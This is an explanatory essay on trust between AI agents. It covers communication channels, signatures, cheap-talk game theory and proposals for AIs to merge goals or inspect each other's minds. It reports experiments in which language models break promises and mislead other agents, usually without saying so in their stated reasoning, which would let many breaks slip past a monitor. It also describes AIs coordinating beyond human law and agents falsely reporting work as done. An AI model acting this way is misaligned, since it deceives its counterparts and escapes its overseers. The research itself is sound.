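# Reliable communication and shared memory as a basis for trust between AI agents

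## What one agent must know before it can trust another

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or a database, and observes the result. Agents form a multi-agent system when one agent's actions can affect another's. One agent trusts another when it acts on what the other reports or promises, even though it (or the people it works for) would be worse off if the other proved wrong, dishonest or compromised by an attacker. A channel is any means by which information passes from one agent to another, such as a message or a file that both can open.

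People who have to rely on one another have mostly speech and writing to judge by. Software agents can also send exact copies of data, pass on the internal numbers from which a model computes its next word, and share a store of records. Some researchers expect these richer channels to make good grounds for trust easier to find. Others think incentives limit how much any channel can help. Another argument is that agents should keep to messages people can read, since people have to oversee them.

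### Five questions about one order

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs 400 pumps by Friday. A supplier's agent replies that 400 are in stock and will arrive on Friday. If the purchasing agent relies on this, it turns other suppliers away, and if the pumps then fail to come, the production line stops. Five things can go wrong, each independently of the others:

- Integrity: did the message arrive unaltered? A fault or an attacker along the route could turn 40 into 400.
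- Source: who sent it? An impostor could be using the supplier's name.
- Meaning: do both sides read it the same way? The supplier may count cartons, or mean that the pumps leave its warehouse on Friday.
- Truth: are there 400 pumps? The supplier's agent could be lying, or it could be repeating a database that nobody has updated since the last big sale.
- Conduct: will the supplier deliver? The pumps may be there on Monday and go to a higher bidder on Thursday.

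A better channel directly helps an agent establish whether a message arrived intact, who sent it and what it means. There is dispute over whether it also helps the agent judge if the message is true and how the supplier will act, since these depend on the state of a warehouse and on what the supplier stands to gain.

Agents need to mean the same thing by the terms they exchange, which is easy to overlook. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in two organisations. Each agent then acts on its own reading, and neither detects an error. A platform can enforce a common message format, but that doesn't settle what the fields mean, so the organisations also have to agree on what words like "delivery" commit them to.

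*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) divides the problem differently, into five dimensions of a whole network: participants, authority, information, collaboration and settlement. It recommends reporting a profile across them instead of a single trust score. Results for a single message should be kept separate too, since a perfect result on integrity does not make up for a false stock figure. The pump order example also assumes that the supplier gave its agent the power to commit stock. Without that authority, which belongs under conduct, the promise may bind nobody.

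### Trust and warranted trust

An agent can rely on another for bad reasons without being let down. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) is about people trusting AI models, but its distinction between trustworthiness and warranted trust also applies between agents. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract (a stated behaviour, such as giving correct stock figures) if it can keep to that contract. Trust in the model is warranted if that trustworthiness causes it. The paper's test is to measure the trust, make the model better or worse at keeping the contract, and measure the trust again. If the trust doesn't change, something else was causing it.

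Suppose the purchasing agent relies on the supplier's agent because its messages are neatly laid out. The messages would be just as neat if the warehouse were empty, so this reliance is unwarranted even when the figure happens to be right. The purchasing agent needs evidence that would probably have looked different if the supplier's agent were unreliable. Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of such evidence. One is the model's reasoning, if the observer can follow it and recognise sound reasoning for the task. The other is the model's behaviour, in past use or on tests that resemble future cases.

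Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, ran a similar test with agents on both sides. Four agents play a cooperative escape game, and the team gets out only when one of them volunteers a correct four-part password. Each agent has the answer to one part. It can pay a coin to check another part, or skip the check and risk being eliminated for a wrong password. Three of the agents ran the model under study, and the fourth followed a script so that Chen could set its reliability. Chen measured trust as the drop in checks per game compared with the same model with no memory of earlier games.

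With a scripted teammate that never erred, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks from 4.9 a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 cut its checks from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as often as before, going from 6.2 to 5.7. When the teammate gave one wrong answer in the opening game, Opus made 2.1 checks a game and GPT-5.1 made 1.2 over the reliable games that followed, so their checking did respond to the teammate's record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits this pattern less well. It made about 2.2 checks a game with or without the early failure, and increased to 2.9 only when the teammate failed twice after a run of good games.

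The samples are small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate. The game gave every agent the same goal, and the scripted agent had no motive for its wrong answers. The experiment is therefore evidence about trust between agents whose interests agree, but not about cases where interests conflict, such as a supplier with a better offer elsewhere.

### The kinds of channel

Most agents built on language models write to one another in prose. A language model handles text as tokens: whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The receiving agent's model must then process the finished message from its first token.

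Some information is lost when a model puts its internal state into words. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of non-verbal channels between models, Liu (2026) puts the most one token can convey at about 15 to 17 bits, and choosing a token discards the alternatives that the model had also weighted. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that many internal states lead to the same sentence, so the receiver cannot recover the state that produced it. "We have 400" reads the same whether 400 was far ahead of every other figure in the model's computation or only just ahead of 40. The argument is sound but theoretical, and a sender can always use more words to describe its doubts. People can also read prose, which is a large advantage.

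Structured messages replace sentences with labelled fields, such as item, quantity, unit and date. The idea is older than language models. Zhou and colleagues point to KQML and ACL, two earlier languages for software agents that fixed the preconditions and expected effects of each type of message. A current example is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). An early version of Google's specification, 0.2.1, describes agents that cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". This makes sense for the pump order, since neither firm wants to open its systems to the other, but it gives the purchasing agent very little information about how the supplier's agent arrived at its figure.

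Hidden-state messages instead carry the model's internal numbers. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a new list, called a hidden state. Within each layer, the model also computes a key and a value for every token, which are also lists of numbers. It uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information that later tokens take from it. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a token. The cache is, in effect, a processed form of the text so far, so a second, compatible model that receives it can continue as though it had processed the same text.

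Liu recommends such messages for agents that work closely together, have compatible models and exchange intermediate results that no user needs to see. Liu recommends natural language where agents belong to different organisations or people must oversee them. On that advice, the pump order should be in natural language, as should messages in many of the cases where trust is hardest to establish.

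Agents could also exchange weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Anyone who has a model's weights can run a full copy of it. With the supplier's weights, the purchasing agent could test a copy on thousands of invented orders and see how often it overstated stock, learning far more than it would from a message about one order. But an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, tools and stored records, and a file of weights does not show that the supplier is running that model. Suppliers would also have commercial reasons not to share their weights.

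Shared memory is a store of records that several agents can read and at least some can write. Unlike a message, which goes to a chosen recipient at a given moment, a record stays in place and may reach agents its writer did not have in mind. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connect their agents, but that agents within one organisation may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code. In the pump order, the supplier could open its inventory table to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent would then rely on whoever can write to the table, and on how recently they updated it, instead of relying on the supplier's agent for the stock figure.

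### What signatures and authentication codes prove

Cryptography can provide strong evidence of a message's integrity and source on any of these channels. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. If the receiver computes the same value as the sender did, the data has almost certainly not changed by accident. A hash alone does not protect against an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new hash to go with it, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government*.

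A message authentication code solves this problem with a secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation. A match shows that the message is unaltered and came from someone who holds the key. This is enough for the purchasing agent. But if the supplier later denied having promised 400 pumps, the purchasing agent could not prove the promise to a judge, because it holds the same key and could have written the message itself.

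To make a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key that it keeps to itself, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Since only the holder of the private key could have produced it, the signature can convince an outsider as well as the receiver. Signatures need more computation than authentication codes but far fewer keys. By NIST's figures, 1,000 parties need 499,500 keys for every pair to share a separate one, while 1,000 key pairs are enough for all of them to sign.

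An agent still needs evidence that a public key belongs to a real supplier. This is usually a certificate, in which an authority vouches for the link, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes. In A2A, agents publish cards that describe them, and a card can carry a signature. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's procedure, the checking agent puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, then fetches the signer's public key and tests the signature. An impostor can sign its own card with its own key, so the checking agent also needs an independent reason to accept that key as the supplier's.

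Neither tool shows whether the message is true. A signed claim of 400 pumps is only as reliable as the database behind it. A valid signature also does not show that the agent was working properly when it signed, because an attacker who has taken over the supplier's agent can sign with the supplier's real key.

### When interests differ

How much this gap matters depends a good deal on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues separate three settings. Where one organisation runs every agent, each can rely on another because of its origin. Where several organisations accept common rules, a contract or a platform mediates between them. In open environments, nobody vouches for any agent, so verification is the only basis for trust. Common ownership removes most of the motive to deceive, though an agent with an honest owner can still be mistaken or compromised.

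The standard model of divergent interests is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate. In the pump order, the supplier can reserve the pumps or sell them to whoever pays most. The buyer can keep its order or cancel late if it finds a cheaper offer. The table lists the buyer's payoff first and the supplier's second.

| | Supplier keeps the deal | Supplier breaks it |
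|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer keeps the deal, the supplier gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the buyer breaks the deal, the supplier gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. The supplier therefore does better by breaking the deal in either case, and by symmetry so does the buyer. If both follow their own interest, each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both kept the deal.

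If both agents instead belong to one owner who cares only about their total payoff, the dilemma disappears, even though the channel between them is unchanged. The total is 6 if both keep the deal, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so keeping the deal is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

When the agents have separate owners, a promise to reserve the pumps changes none of the numbers in the table. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk because the sender loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and it cannot be checked. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims to have finished a job when it has not. They add that an owner's good intentions may not be enough, because a running agent can settle on a bargaining strategy its owner never asked for.

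A contract can change the payoffs. If breaking the deal carries a fine of more than 2, the supplier does better by keeping it, whatever the buyer does. A court or platform can impose that fine only if it can establish who promised what, and a signed message is good evidence of that. The channel can then affect whether the supplier keeps the deal, but only because someone can collect the fine.

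## The view that richer channels make trust easier

In the pump order, the supplier's promise did not change either firm's payoffs. People who expect richer channels to help with trust reply that AI agents may be able to do more than make promises. One agent might absorb what another has learned, combine its goals with the other's, examine the other's mind directly, or disclose how its plans would change if conditions did. These ideas come from different people, some of whom were not writing about trust, and each is relevant to a different part of the pump order.

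### Copying what another agent has learned

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, argues that digital models can pass on knowledge far faster than people. The abstract of his MIT talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes thousands of identical agents that study different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

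All the copies start with the same weights. Each processes its own data and computes how to change every weight to fit that data better. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and all apply the average. If one of two copies would raise a weight by 0.04 and the other would lower it by 0.02, both raise it by 0.01. The copies therefore stay identical, and each has learned from data it never processed.

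Hinton puts a sentence at about a hundred bits of information. Copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they average, or ten billion times as much, as he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, makes the more modest claim that digital models are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". None of these figures is a measurement, and copies that study similar data will propose many of the same changes, so they learn less than a trillion bits from each exchange. Even if the true figure is much lower, language is very slow by comparison.

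In the pump order example, averaging the copies' weights would prevent them from mistaking cartons for pumps, because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Averaging does much less to prevent factual errors. If one copy learned from an out-of-date stock list, the average passes a diluted form of the error to all the others.

The method also works only between copies of the same network. A change proposed for one weight is meaningless in a network of a different design, because that network has no corresponding weight. Hinton says that when machines cannot share weights, the newer one can instead imitate the older one's outputs. He compares this to education and calls it slow and painful.

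Weight sharing works best where trust is least in doubt, because one owner usually runs all the copies and they have little motive to betray each other. It also requires trust to begin with, since a purchasing agent that accepted weight changes from a supplier would be letting the supplier rewrite its behaviour. Copies may not keep the same goals. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, imagines a group of generally intelligent AIs that may start out identical and could exchange data at any rate their designers allow, but he still expects that different members may have conflicting goals.

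Zhou and colleagues make a related case against language, focused on coordination between agents. They argue that the information lost when a model puts its state into words builds up over a long exchange, because the receiver bases each reply on an imperfect estimate of the sender's state. They measure the total loss by adding up the expected squared difference between state and estimate over every turn, and argue that better prompts or added memory cannot reduce it to zero while the agents use ordinary language. They propose computing messages directly from the sender's state and building models that can take in such messages, so that the receiver recovers a state close to the sender's.

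The calculation leaves out correction, however. A purchasing agent that is unsure whether "400" means pumps or cartons can ask. It also needs only a few facts, not the supplier's whole internal state, and text carries the number 400 exactly. Zhou and colleagues also blame language when agents report a job as complete without having done it. But a richer message would expose such a false report only if the sender's internal state registered that the job was undone. Their argument is again mostly about meaning, and they assume that designers build the agents to work together on a shared task.

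### Combining goals so that nothing is left to betray

A more radical proposal is to remove the conflict of interest itself. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, thinks AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people, and on a larger scale, for example by merging. Dai considers agents with utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Two such agents could each adopt the same compromise between their utility functions, in a way that the other can verify. Or they could build a successor with the compromise function and hand over their resources to it.

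Dai says that people cannot do this. When a reader suggested that parents do something similar by passing their values to their children, Dai answered that parents hand over their resources as late as possible, while merging AIs would do so as soon as possible. Another reader added that noble families often arranged marriages for this purpose, to avoid damaging conflicts.

In the pump order, merging would have the same effect as common ownership. Suppose the merged agent weights the buyer's payoff by w and the supplier's by 1 − w. If both sides keep the deal, the result is worth 3 whatever w is. If only the buyer breaks it, the result is worth 5w, and if only the supplier does, 5(1 − w). The merged agent therefore prefers to keep the deal if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.7 it would rather have the buyer cancel late, which is worth 3.5. The supplier would then get 0, less than the 1 it gets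 when both firms break the deal, so it would refuse to merge on those terms. The two sides therefore have to agree on the weights before they can combine their goals.

One reader of Dai's post thought this kind of bargaining was a large obstacle to cooperation between people and would also be one between AIs. Dai replied that enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Large companies lose a great deal to shirking, infighting and the cost of monitoring staff, because they have no way to enforce an agreement that everyone will stop.

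In another example from the discussion, two countries, A and B, both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nobody can hold A to the result, A can go to war after losing the roll, which raises B's overall chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99. Both countries already know everything relevant, so better information would not help, but a merger would, because no separate A would be left to break the deal.

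The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should want capable machines to keep peace among themselves by the same laws that protect human property. Dai thinks merged AIs would have no use for such laws, so people would lose that protection. By the same reasoning, the fine for breaking the pump contract would be unnecessary. Dai also doubts that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people shut it down or change how it works, could merge with one that isn't corrigible. This is a practical difficulty for any agent that works for somebody, since a supplier that can overrule its agent can also undo the agent's earlier agreements.

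Readers raised several objections to the proposal. One was that a capable AI may have no explicit utility function, only goals spread through a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai answered that it would be enough to isolate the parts of each network that encode the goals, without writing the goals down, and then optimise for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs' goals could not be isolated, Dai expected rivals with separable goals and nearly the same intelligence to outcompete them, because those rivals could merge. Dai also conceded that the AIs would probably have to look inside each other's networks to agree on the weights.

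The same reader thought coordination might even be harder for AIs than for people. A program that can copy itself anywhere in the world may be able to break an agreement and escape punishment, while a person has a body and can't easily hide from the government. AIs could also differ in their goals and ways of thinking far more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

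Dai answered both points with a general argument first made in reply to Hanson, who had found the claim implausible on its face. Dai argued that designers, or some process of selection, will be able to explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds will coordinate much better than people do, and designers will look for them because coordination brings a large competitive advantage.

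The general argument is only that minds with some way round the problem probably exist and that somebody will want to build them. It does not show that a program that copies itself would be easier to punish. Its last step is also open to doubt. In a related post, Dai argued that AI will greatly increase economies of scale. Ngo, in reply, expected differences in intelligence between AIs to matter so much more that lower coordination costs would not be a big deal. Hanson also objected that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Dai asked what the other causes were, since most real-world coordination costs seemed to come from differences in values.

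If merging worked, it would settle how the agents behave more completely than any contract, since the supplier's agent would no longer want to sell the pumps to someone else. Neither side would learn from it how many pumps are in the warehouse. The agents can start with opposed goals, which weight sharing handles badly, but each agent's goals have to be in a form that the other can find and check. Each also has to be able to verify that the other has adopted the compromise, because an agent that only pretended to could collect its share of the merged resources and keep pursuing its original goals.

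### Inspecting minds and building a third agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect AIs to be able to do this. They make the claim in passing in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There they explain why they think a society of AIs would not respect human property. One reason is that AIs will probably have ways to coordinate that people can't share.

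The most direct method is for each AI to inspect the other's mind and verify that it is honest. An AI could then check whether another planned to steal from it instead of guessing. If that proves too hard, an AI might redesign itself so that others can easily see it is trustworthy, or two AIs could oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. According to a footnote, this is a lot of trouble, but many new deals become possible once the parties can guarantee they will keep them.

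Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not join in, because a person invited to oversee the building of a joint AI could not propose a trustworthy design or tell an honest proposal from a dishonest one.

Some readers who discussed Dai's post made a similar case based on what computers can already do. A program can show its source code and an exact record of its memory, which is better evidence than the stories and faulty recollection that people have to rely on. But another reader pointed out that an agent may reveal whatever code will get the other side to do what it wants. An agent that took such disclosures at face value would be easy to exploit, and one that always disclosed everything might be too.

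For the pump order, inspection would let the purchasing agent see whether the supplier's agent meant to reserve the pumps and whether it believed its own stock figure. The figure could still be wrong, because an honest agent with an out-of-date database would pass the inspection.

The two firms could do more by jointly building an agent that holds the buyer's payment, controls the warehouse's outgoing orders and releases the money when the pumps leave. Neither firm would then need to trust the other's agent with the payment or the orders. They would still have to agree that the new agent was sound and that neither had tampered with it, and the agent would still depend on an accurate stock count.

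Both proposals require the inspector to understand the other mind well enough to notice a deception that an equally capable mind has prepared, but neither requires shared goals or a common design. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AIs much more intelligent than people, and they give no evidence that any existing system can do this.

### Sharing how a plan would change

The remaining argument is backed by experiments. A team at MIT, its Project Iceberg and the network company Cisco developed the Ripple Effect Protocol, a set of rules under which agents tell one another what they have decided and how that decision would change if conditions did. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) calls the information about how a decision would change a sensitivity. In one of its examples, a supply-chain agent orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose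 by 10%.

The agents work without a central controller. In each round, an agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities, then makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity. Software beside the agent combines the neighbours' sensitivities, using either a numerical rule or a language model. The result updates a few shared quantities, such as a target inventory level, which feed into the agent's next decision.

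In *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (2026), published through the MIT Media Lab, first author Ayush Chopra ran a fishery test of the protocol. He based it on Fishbanks, a game that John Sterman of MIT has run with human teams for over thirty years. Six companies fish the same ocean, and each decides every round how many boats to send out. More boats bring in more profit, but the fish recover slowly. Human teams usually destroyed the stock within five or six rounds.

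Chopra replaced the companies with six identical AI agents, each trying to maximise its own catch over 35 rounds. In one version the agents exchanged decisions and written reasons, in the style of the Agent2Agent protocol, and in the other they used the Ripple Effect Protocol. Both groups overfished at the start, driving the population from roughly 2,500 to under 200, but diverged after that.

| Outcome | Plain messages | Ripple Effect Protocol |
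|---|---|---|
| Fish population after the crash and any recovery | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

The agents with the protocol caught about 30% more fish and made about 74% more profit. Chopra attributes the difference to timing. Most agents using plain messages eventually cut back, but at different times, and a single company that fished heavily while the others held back could undo a recovery. Agents with the protocol cut back at about the same time and let the stock rebuild, then overfished and recovered again.

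The 2025 paper contains a different run of the fishery, with smaller gains. Twelve agents fished for eight seasons, and the results are averaged over five trials. The protocol raised the paper's index of sustainability by 25.2% and kept the stock above the viable level for two more seasons, but the stock still collapsed. The agents with plain messages made a 2.5% loss, while those with the protocol avoided one. This run does not match the paper's general description of its methods, which gives five to eight agents for the fishery and 20 rounds for every simulation.

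All the agents in the paper ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, far weaker than current ones. The model, network and delivery method were the same with and without the protocol, so none of them explains the gains.

They also tested the protocol on the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next in line. Deliveries take time and each firm knows only its own stock and its neighbour's orders, so a small rise in customer demand can grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. After customer demand doubled in round four, total costs were $7,300 with plain messages and $4,251 with the protocol. With the protocol, orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. All the firms benefit from a stable chain, so the game tests coordination more than trust.

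Chopra and colleagues attribute the gains to agents sharing sensitivities, but the protocol also uses software to turn that information into shared targets. In the fishery, the target is a sustainable quota, and agents may fish less simply because they receive one. The comparison group already sent free-form explanations along with its decisions. A third group that sent sensitivities as ordinary messages, with no software to combine them, would show how much the richer information contributes by itself.

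Unlike the Beer Game, the fishery involves a conflict of interest, which makes it better evidence about trust. A company that keeps its boats in port loses out if the others send theirs out. Chopra and colleagues say that transparency about each company's willingness to cooperate "allows trust to emerge without explicit enforcement". They measured fish, money and coordination, but did not test whether an agent would stop relying on a neighbour whose signals were false.

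A sensitivity mainly helps with meaning and conduct. The purchasing agent learns from it what the supplier expects to do if a better offer arrives, which is more useful than a bare promise to deliver. But the supplier has to report it honestly, and Chopra says that sensitivities are neither commitments nor promises. A fishing company could announce that it will hold back if the others do, wait for them to keep their boats in port, and then send out its whole fleet. The 2025 paper assumes cooperative agents with no malicious intent and leaves agents that misreport their sensitivities to future work.

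## The view that incentives limit trust whatever the channel

People who see incentives as the main obstacle to trust think a receiver can believe a sender only as far as the sender's interests make honesty worthwhile, and that sending more data does not change those interests. For example, a faster channel would carry a fishing company's false promise to limit its catch just as well as a true one.

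*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives a precise economic version of this argument. It models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know before acting. The two want similar but not identical things, and the sender's message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not directly affect either one's payoff. In the model, the difference between what they want limits how much the message can convey.

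### What a biased supplier can convey

Suppose the supplier can deliver anywhere from 0 to 400 pumps by Friday, and the buyer thinks every number is equally likely. The buyer wants to order exactly as many as will arrive on time and get the rest elsewhere. The supplier would like an order 20 pumps larger than that, because it can deliver the extra pumps late and still get paid. The supplier learns how many it can deliver by Friday and sends a message, and then the buyer places an order. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the one it wanted.

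Rescaling the range from 0–400 to 0–1 gives the standard textbook case. The state ω, the number of pumps the supplier can deliver, is uniformly distributed on that range. The buyer's payoff from an order a is −(a − ω)², and the supplier's is −(a − ω − b)². The supplier's bias b is 20/400, or 0.05.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side would gain by changing its own while the other's stays the same. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval the state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist. They supplied a correct proof, and the theorem stands.)

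A buyer who learns only the interval orders its midpoint. To give the supplier no reason to misreport, each boundary must fall where the supplier is indifferent between reporting the interval below and the one above. If those intervals have lengths ℓ and m, their midpoints lie ℓ/2 below the boundary and m/2 above it. The supplier's preferred order is b above the boundary, and it is indifferent when both midpoints are equally far from that order. This requires ℓ/2 + b = m/2 − b, so m = ℓ + 4b. With a bias of b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one below it.

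Three intervals therefore have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.2 and ℓ + 0.4. They add up to 1 when ℓ is about 0.133, which puts the cutoffs near 0.133 and 0.467.

| Supplier's report | Range of the state | Pumps in stock | Buyer orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0 to 53 | 27 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 53 to 187 | 120 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 187 to 400 | 293 |

A fourth interval does not fit, since the lengths would add up to more than 1.2. The supplier's message can therefore convey about 1.4 bits on average, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Conveying the exact number of pumps would take about 8.6 bits. The limit is the same however much data the agents exchange.

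The number of intervals depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals and a bias of 0.12 only two. At 0.25 there is only one, so a supplier that wanted an order 100 pumps too large could convey nothing. Less informative equilibria also exist at every bias, including one in which the buyer ignores the supplier's report.

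### Why the buyer would not believe a finer report

If the buyer took exact figures at face value, a supplier with 160 pumps would report 180 to get the order it wants. Once the buyer learned to subtract 20, the supplier would report 200, and if the buyer then subtracted 40, the supplier would report 220. No rule for reading exact figures lasts, because the supplier always gains by adding 20 more than the buyer subtracts.

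A coarse report avoids this problem because the supplier can only lie by a large amount. With 160 pumps in stock, the supplier wants an order for 180. Reporting "middle" gets it an order for 120, which is 60 too few. Reporting "high" gets it an order for 293, which is 113 too many. The supplier does better by truthfully reporting "middle", so the buyer can believe the report.

The supplier could instead send a copy of its whole stock table. But if it can edit the table first and the buyer can't check the entries, the buyer has to discount the table just as it would a shorter claim. Game theorists have found that adding random errors to the channel can leave both sides better off in this model, so better delivery may not even be an advantage.

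The result depends on strong assumptions. Both sides know the size of the bias, each works out its best response to the other, and they interact only once. Language models may not behave like this.

### How language models report to a receiver with other interests

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender. They gave each one the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. They varied the bias from 0 to 0.12. Some prompts instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, others emphasised honesty, and a neutral version did neither.

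The models revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. They typically reported the true state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports came within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing about the state) to 1 (it reveals the state fully), the messages scored 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, against 0.18 in equilibrium. These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

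A buyer who knew this habit could subtract 20 from every figure and get the exact stock. In the experiment, a statistical procedure made this correction after being fitted to messages whose true states were known. A real buyer could learn the correction only by finding out afterwards how much stock the supplier had.

The habit may not last, either. In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The older models never did so in more than 0.5%. GPT-5.5 gave the boundaries of all seven intervals to six decimal places. The original scoring program missed this because it read "Interval 7" as the number 7, and the researchers corrected it after seeing the data.

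The newer models can therefore withhold information strategically, but they did so only when given the hint. This gives a buyer little protection, because a supplier could give its own agent the same hint.

### Promises that the experimenters assigned

Crawford and Sobel's model is about facts the sender already knows, but the purchasing agent also needs to know whether the supplier will keep its word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games in which agents announce an action publicly and then choose one privately.

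| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Everyone splits the bill equally |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying pays 0 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0; the others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| Fishing | 0 to 5 fish | Each keeps its catch, unless the total exceeds three per agent, when all get nothing |
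| Public goods | 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half and everyone shares it equally |
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice one's own |

The researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models make them. In the prompt, they told each model what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, instructed it to maximise its payout, and asked for its actual choice and a brief reason. They tested every distinct combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, and took the most common of five answers as the model's decision. Each game was played once, so no other agent could remember a broken promise or punish it.

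On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size had little effect. Shi and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories by comparing the result with what would have happened if everyone had kept their promises.

| Category | Agent's own payoff | Group's outcome | Rate where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | No worse | 72.9% |
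| Selfish | Better | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No better | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No better | No better | 19.3% |

Many broken promises were therefore harmless or even helpful. In one fishing scenario, three agents share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has promised to catch two fish and the others four each, which makes ten. It breaks its promise if it catches only one, but it saves the lake and earns more.

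The 56.6% figure covers every possible set of announcements, including many that a sensible agent would never make, so it does not estimate how often agents break their own promises. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably break its own too, but a model may be more likely to break a promise it did not choose.

They also had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations given for 20,428 deviations and concluded that most promise-breaking happens without stated awareness. About half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging the change. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms. The remaining 16% used words such as "lie" or included strategic reasoning about the announcements.

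The result varies a lot by model. GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83% of its explanations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left it out of 26%. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have been aware of the promise without mentioning it. Even so, a monitor that searched an agent's explanations for signs of deceit would miss many of the broken promises.

### Promises that the agents made themselves

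In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents play one of the same six games for ten rounds and make their own promises. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, makes a public announcement in turn, reads the others' announcements and then chooses. It then sees what everyone did and gives each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it can consult in the next round. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, in single-model and mixed groups, with 20 repetitions of each of the 126 conditions.

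When all the agents in a group ran the same model, the rate of broken promises depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the diner's dilemma and 15.3% in the weakest-link game. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% in the fishing game to 98.6% in the bar game, and Claude's ranged from zero in the weakest-link game to 61.9% in the volunteer's dilemma. The incentive view would predict the low rates in the weakest-link game, since effort above the group's lowest is wasted and an agent gains little by misleading the others about its own effort.

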